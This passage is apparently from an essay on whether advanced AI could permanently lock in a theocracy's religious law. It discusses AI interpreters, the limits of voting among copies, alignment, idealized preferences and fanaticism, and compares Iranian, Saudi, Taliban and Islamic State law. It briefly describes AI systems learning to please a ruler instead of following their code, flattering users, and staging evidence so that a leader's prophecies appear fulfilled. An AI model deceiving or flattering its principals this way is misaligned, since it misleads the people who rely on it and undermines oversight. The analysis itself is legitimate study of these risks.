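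The fourth design would emulate one chosen jurist, either by uploading his brain or by training a model on everything he wrote and said. It would give the most definite answers, because the AI could ask the copy any question. But somebody must choose the jurist, and Iran's government already has trouble persuading senior clerics to accept Mojtaba Khamenei as a marja. The designers must also choose a date, since jurists change their minds. In the 1940s Khomeini did not call for clerics to rule the state directly, but by 1970 he did.

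The woman's case is especially awkward for an uploaded jurist. If he rules that an upload is not the person who died, he denies his own authority. He also could not gain new followers, because most Twelver Shia jurists teach that a believer choosing a marja for the first time must choose a living one. If he rules that uploads are alive, his own ruling gives him power, so opponents will have good reason to distrust it.

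Under each of these designs, the AI could preserve something perfectly and people could still disagree about whether it had preserved Islam.

### The override as a way out

Iran's doctrine that the government may suspend a religious rule in the public interest would make all four designs less rigid. Suppose the AI follows the text and has classed uploaded minds as dead, but the state comes to depend on uploaded engineers who refuse to work without legal rights. If the stored code includes this doctrine, the government can declare that the ruling harms the interests of Islam and suspend it for as long as the harm lasts. It would not have to change the Quran or admit that the ruling was wrong.

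With the override in the code, the AI would most reliably preserve the right to decide what the public interest requires. The values of a human ruler or council holding that right could still change, but if the AI held it, the original instructions about the public interest would matter more than most of the code.

Designers who wanted fixed rules would therefore leave the override out. But a modern state often needs to do things that classical jurists did not provide for, which is why Khomeini adopted the override. Over a million years, even a government that had halted technological progress would probably face an emergency its founders had not foreseen.

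### How long a rule might last

A hypothetical example shows how much AI could matter. Suppose each 25-year generation has a 5% chance of revising a particular religious rule. A thousand years contains 40 generations, so the chance that the rule lasts that long unrevised is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%.

Now suppose an AI enforces the rule and the chance of revision is one in a million per year. The rule would have about a 37% chance of lasting a million years. At the human rate, which is roughly 2,000 times higher, its chance of lasting that long would be practically zero. To give the rule a 90% chance of lasting a million years, the AI would have to reduce the chance of revision to about one in ten million per year.

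Nobody has measured either rate. Governments in Iran and Saudi Arabia reversed some rules within a few decades, whereas the Catholic prohibition of interest on loans lasted about seven centuries. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant, though it might rise sharply during a war or a disputed succession.

A hidden flaw in an AI that preserves a religious code may threaten the rule more than the yearly risk of collapse does. If the yearly risk is one in a million, the rule has a 37% chance of lasting a million years. If there is also a one in four chance that the AI has a defect that will bring it down within a few centuries, that figure falls to 28%, and no reduction in the yearly risk could raise it above 75%.

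### Why voting leaves shared errors

Majority voting works very well when copies make mistakes independently. If each of 11 copies has a 10% chance of misjudging a case, the chance that at least six misjudge it is about 0.03%. More copies would reduce it further.

But copies of one AI have the same training and original values. If the designers gave that AI a false hadith, or accidentally taught it to please the ruler instead of following the code, every copy would have the fault. A thousand copies could vote unanimously for the wrong answer, and resetting them would restore the fault.

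*Benchmarking the Legal Reasoning of LLMs in Arabic Islamic Inheritance Cases* (AlDahoul, 2025) reports a small experiment with today's models that points the same way. The majority answer of three models was accurate at most 92.7% of the time. If each model were right 90% of the time and made its mistakes independently, the majority answer would be right about 97% of the time. The three models, two of them from Google, may have differed in accuracy, but they probably missed many of the same questions.

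Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman recognise that errors made by copies of an AI are not always independent. They suggest briefing the copies in different ways, which would expose mistakes that depend on how a case is presented, but not a belief that all the copies share. Separately built systems would help more, though they might interpret the code differently.

Muslim jurists have a similar difficulty with consensus, because the scholars who agreed on a rule had studied the same books. If Sayyid Ahmad Khan was right that Quran 47:4 abolished slavery, jurists had agreed on a mistake for a thousand years.

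### Schism and rival states

Religions have often divided over who may interpret them, and AI interpreters might divide too. Two systems that governed different regions for a century could come to apply the same rule differently. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would reduce this risk by having one central source interpret the code and requiring all other systems to follow it. The central source would be a single point of failure, so they suggest several interpreters that resolve their disagreements before anyone acts. This might keep one government's AI systems consistent, but it would not persuade people who reject that government's authority. If Iran and Saudi Arabia each built such a system, the two could preserve the division between Shia and Sunni.

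In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky's main reason for doubting lock-in is also rivalry between states. Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had argued in a series of essays that AI could make this century the most important in history. He named lock-in as one of the argument's two weakest points. For the technical case, he referred readers to notes by Riedel, probably *Value lock-in notes* (Riedel, 2021).

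Karnofsky thinks advanced technology could remove most of what has destabilised governments, including death, disorder and natural disasters. He is much less sure that it would end military competition. A government with complete control at home would still have to fear attack from abroad. Competition might end if the first country to build advanced AI gained an overwhelming lead, if the great powers agreed to divide up space, or if settlements there proved easy to defend. If it continued, it might favour the most productive and aggressive societies, whatever they believed. Karnofsky finds lock-in plausible but says he is "far from confident" in his reasoning.

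This doubt is especially serious for a religious government that wants to protect its code by barring inquiry. If it stopped research while its rivals continued, it would fall behind and might lose a war. It could safely forbid new ideas only after defeating its rivals or making a reliable agreement with them.

### Can anyone build a loyal guardian?

The argument also assumes that developers can make an advanced AI reliably pursue the goals they intend, which nobody yet knows how to do. Clerics could train an AI until it gave rulings they approved of, but they might not know whether it had learned the code or only what they liked to hear. The models that accepted false premises about Islamic law, or reached correct shares by invalid reasoning, are small examples of this difficulty.

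Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that lock-in requires only an easier version of alignment, because AI of roughly human ability would be enough. A dominant government could also spend years studying each system before using it, because no competitor would be rushing it. This reply is reasonable for a government that is already dominant, but a government would probably need powerful AI to become dominant, and it would be in a hurry then. If alignment failed, the likely result would be rule by misaligned AI, not a return to ordinary politics.

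Religious teaching may be an obstacle too. Some authorities say that only a qualified human may issue a fatwa. Before an AI could become the final interpreter, they would have to change their minds or a ruler would have to overrule them. Their objection does much less to prevent AI enforcement, because enforcing a rule that human clerics have already approved doesn't require an AI to issue a fatwa. A government can, for example, use cameras that detect uncovered hair.

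### Any explicit code could be stored

The technical argument also applies to secular values. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention AI that would ensure democratic decisions or enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction, and they imagine libertarians trying to protect individual freedom forever. A secular constitution would raise the same difficulties as the Quran. For example, an AI that guarded a right to life would have to decide whether deleting an uploaded mind was murder.

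Religion might still affect how willing a government was to use the technology. A ruler who believes that God has given a final and complete law has a strong reason to protect it from change, and may consider some questions sinful even to ask. But a believer may think that jurists are fallible and that each generation must reason from the sources again. Iran's constitution calls for continuous ijtihad. An AI that always returned to the founders' interpretation would preserve their conclusions but end the practice jurists had used to reach them.

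## Whether believers' values would change with more knowledge

An AI that always returned to the founders' interpretation would preserve their mistakes. Its designers could instead tell it to serve the founders' idealized preferences, meaning what the founders would want after learning more and thinking longer. Harsh religious rules might then be much less likely to last, because many of them depend partly on factual beliefs that better evidence could change.

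### Harsh rules and factual beliefs

Saudi clerics' objections to women driving and the Taliban's rule that women cover their faces were both based on predicted harms. The Islamic State justified enslaving Yazidi women by claiming the Yazidis had always been pagans. An AI could test such claims by studying countries where women drive and show their faces, or by tracing the history of the Yazidi religion. It might also find evidence that Muhammad never gave an order that a hadith attributes to him. It would have much more trouble testing whether God exists or wants adulterers flogged, because believers and unbelievers disagree about what would count as evidence.

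The reason people give for a rule may also not be their real one. Saudi Arabia's grand mufti dropped his prediction about women drivers once the king had lifted the ban. If an AI had only corrected the prediction, he might have raised a new objection.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the best-known account of idealized preferences, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) tries to deal with this problem. He imagines a man called Fred who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B. Fred wants the diamond, not a particular box, so someone who knew this and wanted to help him would not simply hand him box A.

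In a harder example, Fred wants to kill Steve because he hates him, though he says it is because Steve hurts people. But Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. Yudkowsky supposes that Fred's wish to be free of hatred would grow stronger over the years, even after he learned that celestial beings were a myth. A less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan to kill Steve, so an AI that served his idealized preferences would not carry it out. A persecutor who believes that God is merciful might change in the same way, whether or not he kept his faith.

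Yudkowsky wanted an AI to predict what all of humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had matured together, and then to act where their wishes agreed. He distinguished conclusions people would accept as soon as they heard them explained from "medium-distance" ones, which would seem obvious only after long education and argument. He meant the procedure as a starting point that people's idealized wishes could replace, and he warned that he might abandon the idea within a year.

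### The al-Qaeda programmers

People sometimes asked Yudkowsky what would happen if programmers from al-Qaeda wrote a powerful AI. He first answered that it would fill the solar system with tiny copies of the Quran. He expected almost any careless project to end like this. An AI that learned to make people smile, for example, might fill the solar system with tiny smiling faces. He thought the programmers' religion would hardly matter, and he worried more about well-funded university researchers, who were likely to build a powerful AI first.

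He then supposed that the al-Qaeda programmers were skilled enough to avoid this failure. They still want to destroy Israel and the United States and to subordinate women to men, but they know they are not wise, and they fear ruining the future of Islam through an error they cannot see. One of them suggests they consider what advice would stop even an atheist American Jew from harming Islam if he were writing a superintelligence.

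A colleague would tell the atheist to study the Quran and put it into practice. Others object that he would never agree, and might misread it if he did. They conclude that they could best persuade him by offering advice he would also want them to follow.

Yudkowsky, who puts himself in the atheist's place, thinks the programmers would tell him not to trust his present opinions and to have the AI work out what he would want if he knew more and were a better person. They would still distrust him but could not expect him to include only Muslims, so they would also ask him to include everyone in the world. They might ask that the AI reason at least as far as medium-distance conclusions, believing that humanity would by then have recognised the truth of Islam. Yudkowsky would give the programmers the same advice, so the two sides could agree on a procedure even though they disagree about God.

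This argument assumes that the programmers have studied evolutionary psychology and decision theory, can get past other researchers' mistakes, and are afraid of making their own. Yudkowsky thinks that anyone able to solve the technical problems would need unusual caution, and he supposes that this caution would extend to morality. He leaves out people who want to own the world.

A religious government might obtain the technology without having any of these qualities. It could steal a working system, or hire engineers and ignore their doubts. The Soviet Union, for example, built nuclear weapons without becoming less certain of Marxism.

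The agreement also depends on neither side knowing the result. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would see the predicted outcome and either approve it or stop the AI. He wrote that he would not want the al-Qaeda programmers to discover that "we'll all end up as atheists". He would rather they imagined "Islam triumphant" and did not interfere. The remark is partly a joke, but a programmer who foresaw that his descendants would abandon Islam would have a strong reason to change the procedure. Yudkowsky doubts that people should have such a veto over the future. He points out that many Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, and that even most abolitionists would have been repelled by interracial marriage.

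An AI loyal to one theocratic ruler would offer even less protection. It would idealize only his preferences, so nobody else's wishes would count against his.

### Believers who want to be proved right

David Althaus and colleagues, in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, doubt that more knowledge would moderate fanatical rulers. By fanatics they mean people who combine absolute certainty with hatred of outsiders and a willingness to use any amount of violence, which excludes most religious people. They think a fanatic's strongest desire is often to see his existing beliefs vindicated, so if the world contradicts those beliefs, he may try to change the world. Their example is Yigal Amir, who assassinated the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin in 1995, apparently in part because he wanted predictions in the Torah to come true.

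Such a person could accept every part of Yudkowsky's formula and become no gentler. If he believes that God's revelation is complete, he will think that nothing he learns could improve on it and that revising it would be heresy. The person he wishes he were may be more devout and less easily shaken. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to consider only the desires that a person would want considered. A believer who regards his doubts as temptations from the devil would want them left out, so the AI would predict a man who never doubts.

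Althaus and his co-authors imagine the leader of a theocratic state who gains access to superintelligent AI in 2040. He has had thousands of people tortured and executed, and has sponsored terrorism around the world. He has let guards rape women prisoners before their execution to make sure they are damned. The AI is supposed to do what he would really want. To change his mind, it would have to convince him that his beliefs were false, that he had committed atrocities for nothing and that his enemies had mostly been right. This would destroy everything that gave his life meaning. They ask whether an AI that cared about his interests would instead spare him this by making the world match his beliefs.

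Yudkowsky considered a milder version of this problem. Suppose Fred refuses even to discuss whether the diamond might be in box B, but would be indignant if he opened box A and found it empty. Yudkowsky calls such a wish "muddled". If an AI met too much confusion of this kind, he wanted it to stop or ask for help rather than guess. The leader of 2040 is a harder case because he might never see evidence that he was wrong. A powerful enough AI could arrange what he saw so that every prophecy appeared to come true. Today's chatbots already tend to flatter their users, partly because the people who rate their answers during training often reward agreement.

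The example is persuasive about an AI that puts the leader's comfort first, but less so about one that prioritizes his wish to obey God. If he sincerely wants to obey God, he has a reason to want to know whether he has misunderstood God's commands, however painful the answer. So the result depends on which of his wishes the AI treats as most basic. His past conduct may not show which one is, because a man who has silenced critics for forty years may have been protecting either God's law or his own position.

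Some philosophers have suggested why evidence might not change a fanatic's mind. In *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Fanaticism*, Katsafanas describes his view that a fanatic has a fragile sense of who he is, which he maintains by clinging to certain values as sacred and merging his identity with a group that defends them. Joshua DiPaolo similarly argues that fanatics treat disagreement as a threat to their identity rather than a reason to reconsider. If this is right, information alone might make a fanatic more rigid. An AI might get a different answer by predicting what he would think if he had more information and also felt safe, though he might not accept that this calmer version of himself spoke for him. The psychology is still disputed. Heather Battaly, for example, doubts that fanatics have to be closed-minded.

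### A holy book as the goal

Designers could ignore everyone's preferences and align an AI with a set of principles. Althaus and colleagues consider this safer if reasonable people choose the principles, but warn that it would be disastrous if fanatics had enough influence to make a holy book or *Mein Kampf* the target. Whoever chose a holy book would also have to choose an interpretation of it, either openly or through the texts and examples used in training.

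Yudkowsky objects to any short list of commandments, religious or secular. People care about hundreds of things that no such list mentions, so an AI that followed it exactly might, for example, keep everyone from harm by taking away their liberty. He is equally worried that people who write such lists rarely allow for having got them wrong. A believer may answer that God makes no mistakes, but people do, and they would have to translate God's words into instructions for a machine.

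### What surveys say about science and religion

Althaus and his co-authors also argue that resistance to evidence extends well beyond fanatics. They report that in the World Values Survey, an international research project, more than 50% of people in Iran and more than 90% in Pakistan agreed that "whenever science and religion conflict, religion is always right".

The Iranian figure is correct, but only barely. Of the 1,499 Iranians asked about the statement in 2020, 18.9% strongly agreed and 31.8% agreed, for a total of 50.7% (World Values Survey, 2023). Another 28.7% disagreed, and about a fifth said they did not know. Among those who gave an opinion, 64% sided with religion. These percentages are not weighted to match Iran's population.

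The Pakistani figure fits an earlier round of the survey. In 2012, 1,190 Pakistanis answered the question on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 4 (strongly disagree). Their average answer was 1.34, with a standard deviation of 0.56 (World Values Survey, 2021). Those results are possible only if at most 50 respondents disagreed, so at least 95% agreed.

Many people outside religious states give the same answer:

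| Country and year | Sided with religion over science |
|---|---|
| Pakistan, 2012 | at least 95% |
| Iran, 2020 | 51% |
| Slovakia, 2022 | 31% |
| Czech Republic, 2022 | 18% |

The Slovak and Czech figures come from CEDMO's *Science vs. religion* (2024). Althaus and his co-authors put the American figure at 30%. Rappler (2019) reported on a different survey in the Philippines, an electoral democracy with a Catholic majority. In that survey, 74% said they did not believe science when it disagreed with their religion, although Filipinos also had high trust in scientists.

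These answers seem to measure loyalty to a religion more than opinions about science. Lee (2022) analysed responses from 120,728 people in 71 societies and found that optimism about science only weakly predicted which side they took. The strongest predictor was the belief that only one's own religion is acceptable. This gives the pessimists some support, since teaching people more science might not change their answer. But the study compared different people at one time and did not follow anyone whose knowledge increased.

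The question also makes people choose between science and religion. *Content Matters*, a study of how people see the two, notes research suggesting that well-known polls have exaggerated how many believers see a conflict between them, so many believers may rarely feel one. In a study of 684 people in Britain, the Netherlands and Kazakhstan, described in PsyPost's *Religious believers see compatibility with science while science enthusiasts perceive conflict*, the people with the strongest belief in science tended to see the two as opposed.

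A Muslim could agree that religion is always right and still accept every scientific discovery. The twelfth-century philosopher and judge Ibn Rushd held that truth cannot contradict truth. If a proof conflicted with the apparent meaning of a verse, he argued, scholars should read the verse figuratively. Someone who follows him would conclude from any such conflict that the verse had been misinterpreted.

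The answers also don't measure how much religious law people want. In *Iranians' Attitudes Toward Religion* (2020), a survey by the Netherlands-based research group GAMAAN, 68% of respondents said that the law should exclude religious prescriptions even if religious people were a majority, and only 14.4% wanted the law always to comply with them. The survey was anonymous and online, so secular Iranians may have been more likely to take part. The World Values Survey used interviews, in which some Iranians may have been afraid to sound irreligious. The true level of support for religious law is hard to know, but many people who put religion above science may not want the state to enforce religion.

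Pakistanis gave more varied answers to other questions. In 2018, 53% leaned towards disagreeing that "we depend too much on science and not enough on faith", and 46% towards agreeing (World Values Survey, 2024). In the same survey, almost half leaned towards agreeing that people nowadays often have trouble deciding which moral rules are right, so confidence in a religion evidently does not remove uncertainty about what it requires.

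No survey can show what anyone would believe after a thousand years of study. Surveys of ordinary people are also poor evidence about a theocratic ruler, who may be much more committed to the faith than his subjects or much more cynical about it.

### Doubt and certainty

Many believers accept that they may have misunderstood God. Muslim jurists commonly end a fatwa with the words "God knows best", and the principle that fiqh, the human understanding of Islamic law, can be wrong gives them a religious reason to keep studying. A ruler who accepted that his own interpretation could be wrong might want an AI to find his errors. Catholics and Muslims have given up slavery and other harsh practices without giving up their religion, so an AI could make a believer less cruel without making him an atheist.

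But further study has not always made religious thinkers more moderate. Khomeini thought about government for decades and moved towards clerical rule. Archbishop Lefebvre knew the case for religious freedom well from the bishops' debates at the Second Vatican Council, and he still rejected it.

Some believers, like the al-Qaeda programmers in Yudkowsky's story, welcome inquiry because they expect it to prove them right. Althaus and colleagues suggest that designers could win over some fanatics by telling them that if they are right, more knowledge can only confirm it. But they admit that fanatics are skilled at fitting contrary evidence into what they already believe. A believer might also agree to the inquiry and then withdraw when it began to contradict his beliefs, unless he had given up the power to stop it.

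The same resistance exists among people with no religion. Rudolf Hess declared that Hitler was always right, and the Khmer Rouge taught Cambodians that their organisation could not make mistakes. Katsafanas writes that early modern writers mostly saw fanaticism as religious, while later ones extended the word to far-right and far-left political movements. In the nineteenth century people also used it against abolitionists, so opponents may call someone a fanatic for holding a correct view before most people accept it. A reader's reply to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* adds that confident, supposedly rational worldviews can be dangerous too, citing the killing of between 500,000 and a million people in Indonesia in 1965–66, with encouragement from Western powers.

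An AI that worked out what people would want if they knew more, but did so only for religious people, would miss much of the danger. Secular designers who exempted their own values from this process would be doing what they feared a theocrat would do.

### Whether the procedure could be neutral

A believer may object that idealization is a way to dissolve faith while claiming to respect it. The description of the 2040 leader assumes that his beliefs are false. If "knowing more" means learning from experiments and historical documents but not from revelation or prayer, the designers have settled much of the dispute in advance.

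Yudkowsky gives a partial answer using the Pnakotic Manuscripts, an invented book from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. If the manuscripts really were the source of all goodness, he says, people who knew more would find this out, and the AI would act accordingly. If people would not want a machine without a soul to predict their wishes, the AI would learn that too, and the attempt would end harmlessly.

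This works only if the AI gives people the kind of experience that could show them a book was true. The Muslim theologian al-Ghazali, who died in 1111, wrote that he once lost confidence in both his senses and his reason. No argument restored it, because every argument relied on the faculties he doubted. He said he recovered through a light that God cast into his heart, and he later turned to Sufism, the mystical tradition of Islam. An AI that predicted his views from arguments alone might have concluded that he would remain a sceptic, while one that included the experience would have predicted that he would become one of Islam's most influential defenders. To choose between these predictions, the AI's designers would have to decide whether the light was a source of knowledge or only an event in his brain.

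They might avoid part of this problem by limiting what the AI does with its predictions. Yudkowsky at first proposed that the AI should need much less agreement to prevent something than to impose it. Believers and atheists could then both expect protection from the outcomes they feared most, without resolving their disagreement about God. He made this rule optional before he published the essay, because he worried that requiring broad agreement would make the programmers' early mistakes too hard to correct. A ruler who already controlled the AI would have little reason to accept such a limit, unless he feared his own errors as much as the programmers in the story feared theirs.

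## What a theocracy would forbid and enforce worldwide

If a theocratic ruler controlled a powerful AI and never changed his mind, his existing laws would be the best guide to what he would impose on the world. They would not show whether he wanted to rule the world. The Taliban and the Islamic State both banned musical instruments and made women cover their faces, but the Taliban say they want to govern only Afghanistan, while the Islamic State claimed every Muslim as a subject.

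### How far each regime claims to rule

Iran's constitution combines a worldwide mission with a promise to leave other countries alone. Article 11 declares that all Muslims form a single nation and requires the government to work for the political, economic and cultural unity of the Islamic world. Article 152 commits Iran to defending the rights of all Muslims and to peaceful relations with states that are not hostile to it. Under Article 154, Iran supports the struggles of oppressed people of any religion "in every corner of the globe" while "scrupulously refraining from all forms of interference" in other nations' affairs (Constitute Project translation).

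The drafters were more ambitious in the preamble. They gave the army and the Revolutionary Guards the mission of "extending the sovereignty of God's law throughout the world", and hoped that the new Islamic century, which ends in 2077, would bring a universal government of the oppressed. Iran's leaders have applied these principles selectively. They armed Hezbollah, a Shia movement in Lebanon, in the name of the oppressed, but they helped Bashar al-Assad's government fight an uprising in Syria and have said little about China's detention of Uyghur Muslims.

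Saudi kings call themselves custodians of Islam's two holiest mosques. They do not claim to govern Muslims in other countries, but they have tried to influence what those Muslims believe. The Berkley Center's *Wahhabism and the World* puts the kingdom's spending on religious causes abroad at billions of dollars over more than half a century. Much of this effort went through the Muslim World League, an organisation founded in Mecca in 1962. According to the Pew Research Center, the League paid for mosques and Islamic centres in Europe, often together with movements such as the Muslim Brotherhood that did not share its Wahhabi views. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) dates the heaviest investment to 1982–2005 and says the motives were political, since the kingdom wanted religious legitimacy abroad and a weapon against its enemies.

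In 2017 the Saudi government was still funding a free school in Jakarta and mosques and boarding schools across Indonesia, according to Fulcrum's *The impact and complexity of Saudi funding on the dissemination of Wahhabism*. But the Saudi message had begun to change. Feuer's *Course Correction* (2019) describes how Mohammed bin Salman's government made the League central to its religious reform programme. Muslims abroad could also take Saudi money and ignore the teaching, an option that subjects of a religious state don't have.

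The Taliban's emir uses the early caliphs' title "commander of the faithful", which could imply authority over all Muslims. His government claims much less. In their 2020 agreement with the United States, the Taliban promised not to let anyone use Afghan soil to threaten America or its allies, and in July 2022 the emir gave neighbouring countries a similar assurance and asked them not to interfere in Afghanistan. There are reasons to doubt these promises. An American drone killed al-Qaeda's leader at a house in Kabul later that month, and Pakistan, which accuses the Taliban of sheltering militants who attack it, fought them along the border in October 2025. Even if the Taliban shelter foreign militants, they are not claiming to govern those militants' countries.

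When the Islamic State proclaimed its caliphate in June 2014, it announced that all Muslims owed its leader allegiance and that every other state and group lost its legitimacy wherever the caliphate's power reached. It also expected a decisive war with the rest of the world. In a well-known hadith, a Muslim army defeats the "Romans" near Dabiq, a small town in northern Syria, and goes on to conquer Constantinople. The group captured the town in August 2014, named its magazine after it and dared Western armies to come. In October 2016, Turkish-backed Syrian rebels took Dabiq with little resistance. The group, which had already launched a new magazine named after Rome, said this was not the promised battle and kept its claim to rule.

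A religious institution can also narrow its claim to universal authority. In 1302 Pope Boniface VIII declared that every human being had to submit to the pope to be saved. Until 1983 the Catholic Church claimed that its law bound all baptised Christians, including Protestants. Church law now binds only Catholics, except for rules that the Church attributes directly to God.

### The sentence against Salman Rushdie

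On 14 February 1989 Khomeini sentenced to death Salman Rushdie, a British novelist who was born in India to a Muslim family and had never lived under Khomeini's government. Rushdie had published *The Satanic Verses*, in which a prophet resembling Muhammad briefly accepts three pagan goddesses. In his *Fatwa against Salman Rushdie*, Khomeini condemned the author and all editors and publishers who knew what the book contained, called on Muslims "wherever they may be in the world" to kill them without delay, and said that anyone who died in the attempt would be a martyr.

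Khomeini's fatwa against Salman Rushdie gives no legal reasoning. According to *Fatwa on the Killing of Salman Rushdie*, an article in the Shia encyclopedia WikiShia, jurists have since justified it by the law on insulting the Prophet and by innate apostasy, which applies to people born Muslim who leave the faith. The apostasy argument could not cover Rushdie's non-Muslim publishers. By including them, Khomeini applied Islamic criminal law to non-Muslims in countries where it had never been in force.

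The book had been out for five months when Khomeini issued the fatwa. Sing, in *The Politics of Religious Outrage*, notes that several countries with Muslim populations had banned it by then, but Iran had not. Rivalry with Saudi Arabia may explain the timing. Soviet troops completed their withdrawal from Afghanistan the next day, a success for the Saudi-backed insurgents, and the fatwa drew attention away from it. The Conversation's *Salman Rushdie attack* adds that Saudi Arabia opposed the fatwa and tried to stop Khomeini from using the affair to present himself as chief guardian of the world's Muslims.

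Britain put Rushdie under police protection, and he changed address 56 times in the first six months. In July 1991 attackers killed his Japanese translator and stabbed his Italian translator, and in 1993 a gunman shot his Norwegian publisher. Casteran (2022) notes in *February 14, 1989* that it was never clear whether these attackers were responding to Khomeini. In 1998 President Mohammad Khatami's government assured Britain that it would not carry out the fatwa, but in 2005 Ali Khamenei said he still considered Rushdie an apostate whose killing Islam would allow.

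Iranian officials have argued that only Khomeini could have withdrawn the fatwa, and he died less than four months after issuing it. But Khamenei could have used his power as Leader to override it in the public interest, and chose not to. The fatwa remained dangerous even without a police force to enforce it. In August 2022, 33 years after Khomeini's death, Hadi Matar, an American born after Khomeini issued the fatwa, stabbed Rushdie on a stage in New York State and blinded him in one eye. Prosecutors presented evidence that Matar had researched the fatwa for more than a year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Assailant of author Salman Rushdie found guilty of federal terrorism charges*.

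### Rules the regimes share and rules they dispute

The table compares current law and practice in three states with the rules the Islamic State imposed on its territory between 2014 and 2019. "Shared" means all four have the rule in some form.

| Subject | Iran | Saudi Arabia | Taliban | Islamic State | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving or insulting Islam | Death for insulting the Prophet; judges may also impose it for apostasy | Death possible under uncodified law | Death for male apostates under Hanafi law | Death | Shared |
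| Other religions | Christians, Jews and Zoroastrians recognised; Baha'is not | No public worship except Islam | Small Hindu and Sikh communities tolerated | Christians taxed or expelled; Yazidis killed or enslaved | Disputed |
| Women's movement | Hair covered; wives need a husband's consent for a passport | Adult women may travel alone | Face covered; male relative required for travel | Face covered; male relative required outdoors | Disputed |
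| Girls' schooling | All levels | All levels | Ends after sixth grade | Separate schools | Ban on secondary school peculiar to the Taliban |
| Sex outside marriage or between men | Lashes or death | Lashes or death | Public flogging; stoning permitted | Lashes or death | Ban shared, penalties disputed |
| Pictures of living things | Allowed, with censorship | Allowed | Banned in law, unevenly enforced | Restricted, though the group made its own films | Disputed |
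| Music | Allowed, but women may not sing solo to men | Allowed | Instruments banned | Instruments banned | Disputed |
| Interest | Banned, but banks pay "profit" | Banks charge "commission" | Banned; banks told to convert | Banned | Ban shared in principle |
| Alcohol | Banned for Muslims; 80 lashes | Banned, with a narrow exception for some non-Muslims | Banned | Banned | Shared |
| Corporal punishment | Lashes, amputation, stoning | Lashes and amputation for fixed offences | Public flogging; amputation permitted | Public flogging, amputation, stoning | Shared |

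Most of the shared rules have clear support in the Quran, which condemns wine, *riba* and sex outside marriage and prescribes amputation for theft. The disputed rules depend more on jurists' predictions of harm or on hadith that other jurists interpret differently. Apostasy is an exception, because the Quran sets no earthly punishment for leaving Islam. The death penalty comes from hadith, and many Muslim scholars now reject it. These four regimes therefore agree about apostasy more than Muslims in general do.

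The Islamic State's revival of slavery and the Taliban's ban on girls' secondary schools are also each unique to one regime, so much would depend on which group took power. A world government run by Saudi Arabia's present rulers would let girls finish school and go to concerts, while one run by the Taliban's emir would forbid both.

The punishments in a country's laws don't reliably show whom it executes. Iran's penal code allows courts to impose death for cursing a prophet, for adultery by a married person, for some sex between men and for a fourth conviction for drinking, according to Iran Human Rights' *2025 Annual Report on the Death Penalty*. Yet of the 1,639 executions the group recorded in 2025, the most since 1989, 795 were for drug offences, 747 for murder, 57 for security offences and 37 for rape. None of the known charges was apostasy, adultery or drinking, though the charges in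 the other three cases are unknown.

Hengaw (2025), a Kurdish human rights group, counted at least 1,858 executions that year, so the first list is probably incomplete. It also reported that courts sentenced at least 454 political, civil and religious activists to prison and flogging. The religious laws threaten people even when the state seldom uses them. Iran hanged two men for blasphemy in May 2023, for example. But if a government like Iran's ruled the world, it might execute far more people for smuggling drugs or resisting it than for breaking the religious prohibitions that outsiders fear most.

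A Catholic theocracy that followed current Church teaching would have to let other religions worship freely. It would probably ban abortion and euthanasia, since the Church wants civil law to forbid both, and it might restrict divorce. It is harder to say whether it would ban contraception, because the Church calls contraception sinful but does not teach that the state must punish every sin. A government of traditionalists who agreed with Archbishop Lefebvre might restrict other religions too.

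### Who receives protection

In classical Islamic law, *dhimma* is a contract that protects the lives, property and worship of non-Muslims under Muslim rule. In return, they accept the state's authority and pay a special tax, the jizya. The Quran (9:29) links this tax to people who had received scripture, whom jurists took to be Jews and Christians. Jurists also included Zoroastrians, based on a hadith.

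Protected communities could keep their clergy and family law, and usually their wine and pork, but they were not equal to Muslims. Jurists commonly forbade them to build new places of worship, hold authority over Muslims or testify against a Muslim in court. Rulers enforced these restrictions very unevenly, and many Christians and Jews held high office.

The schools of Islamic law disagreed about who else could receive the contract of protection. Shafi'i jurists and most Hanbalis limited it to Jews, Christians and Zoroastrians. Hanafi jurists also offered it to polytheists outside Arabia, and many Malikis would accept almost any unbeliever. In 2020 about 45% of the world's people were not Muslim, Christian or Jewish, including the 24% who had no religion, the 15% who were Hindu and the 4% who were Buddhist. If a world government adopted the narrow rule, nearly all of them would have no right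 to permanent protection.

No school extends the contract to people who leave Islam, or to Muslims whom a ruler classes as apostates. This is why the Islamic State could tax Christians but kill Shia Muslims. Religions that appeared after Islam are also at risk. Jurists who believe that Muhammad was the last prophet do not recognize the Baha'i faith, which began in nineteenth-century Iran, and many of its first followers were converts from Islam.

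Iran no longer collects jizya, but its law still ranks people by religion. Article 13 of the constitution recognises only three religious minorities. Article 14 requires the government to treat non-Muslims justly as long as they do not conspire against Islam or the Islamic Republic. But under Article 310 of the penal code, a Muslim who kills a follower of an unrecognised religion, such as a Baha'i, is exempt from retribution, so the victim's family cannot demand his execution. Courts can also execute a non-Muslim man for having sex with a Muslim woman, though the code prescribes no such penalty for a Muslim man who has sex with a non-Muslim woman.

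Many Muslims consider the whole system obsolete. The Ottoman Empire abolished the jizya in the 1850s, and most Muslim-majority countries treat non-Muslims as citizens, at least in law. In 2016 Muslim scholars and politicians meeting in Marrakesh called for equal citizenship, citing Muhammad's agreement with the people of Medina, including its Jews. The rulers of a theocracy could therefore make a religious argument for equal citizenship if they wanted to.

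### Alms, forgiveness and limits on the ruler

Many people outside a religion would welcome some of what its law requires. Islamic law obliges Muslims who can afford it to pay zakat, usually 2.5% a year of their savings above a minimum. The Quran lists eight kinds of recipient, including the poor, people in debt and slaves buying their freedom (9:60). Most classical jurists reserved zakat for fellow Muslims, but a government may use other funds to help non-Muslims.

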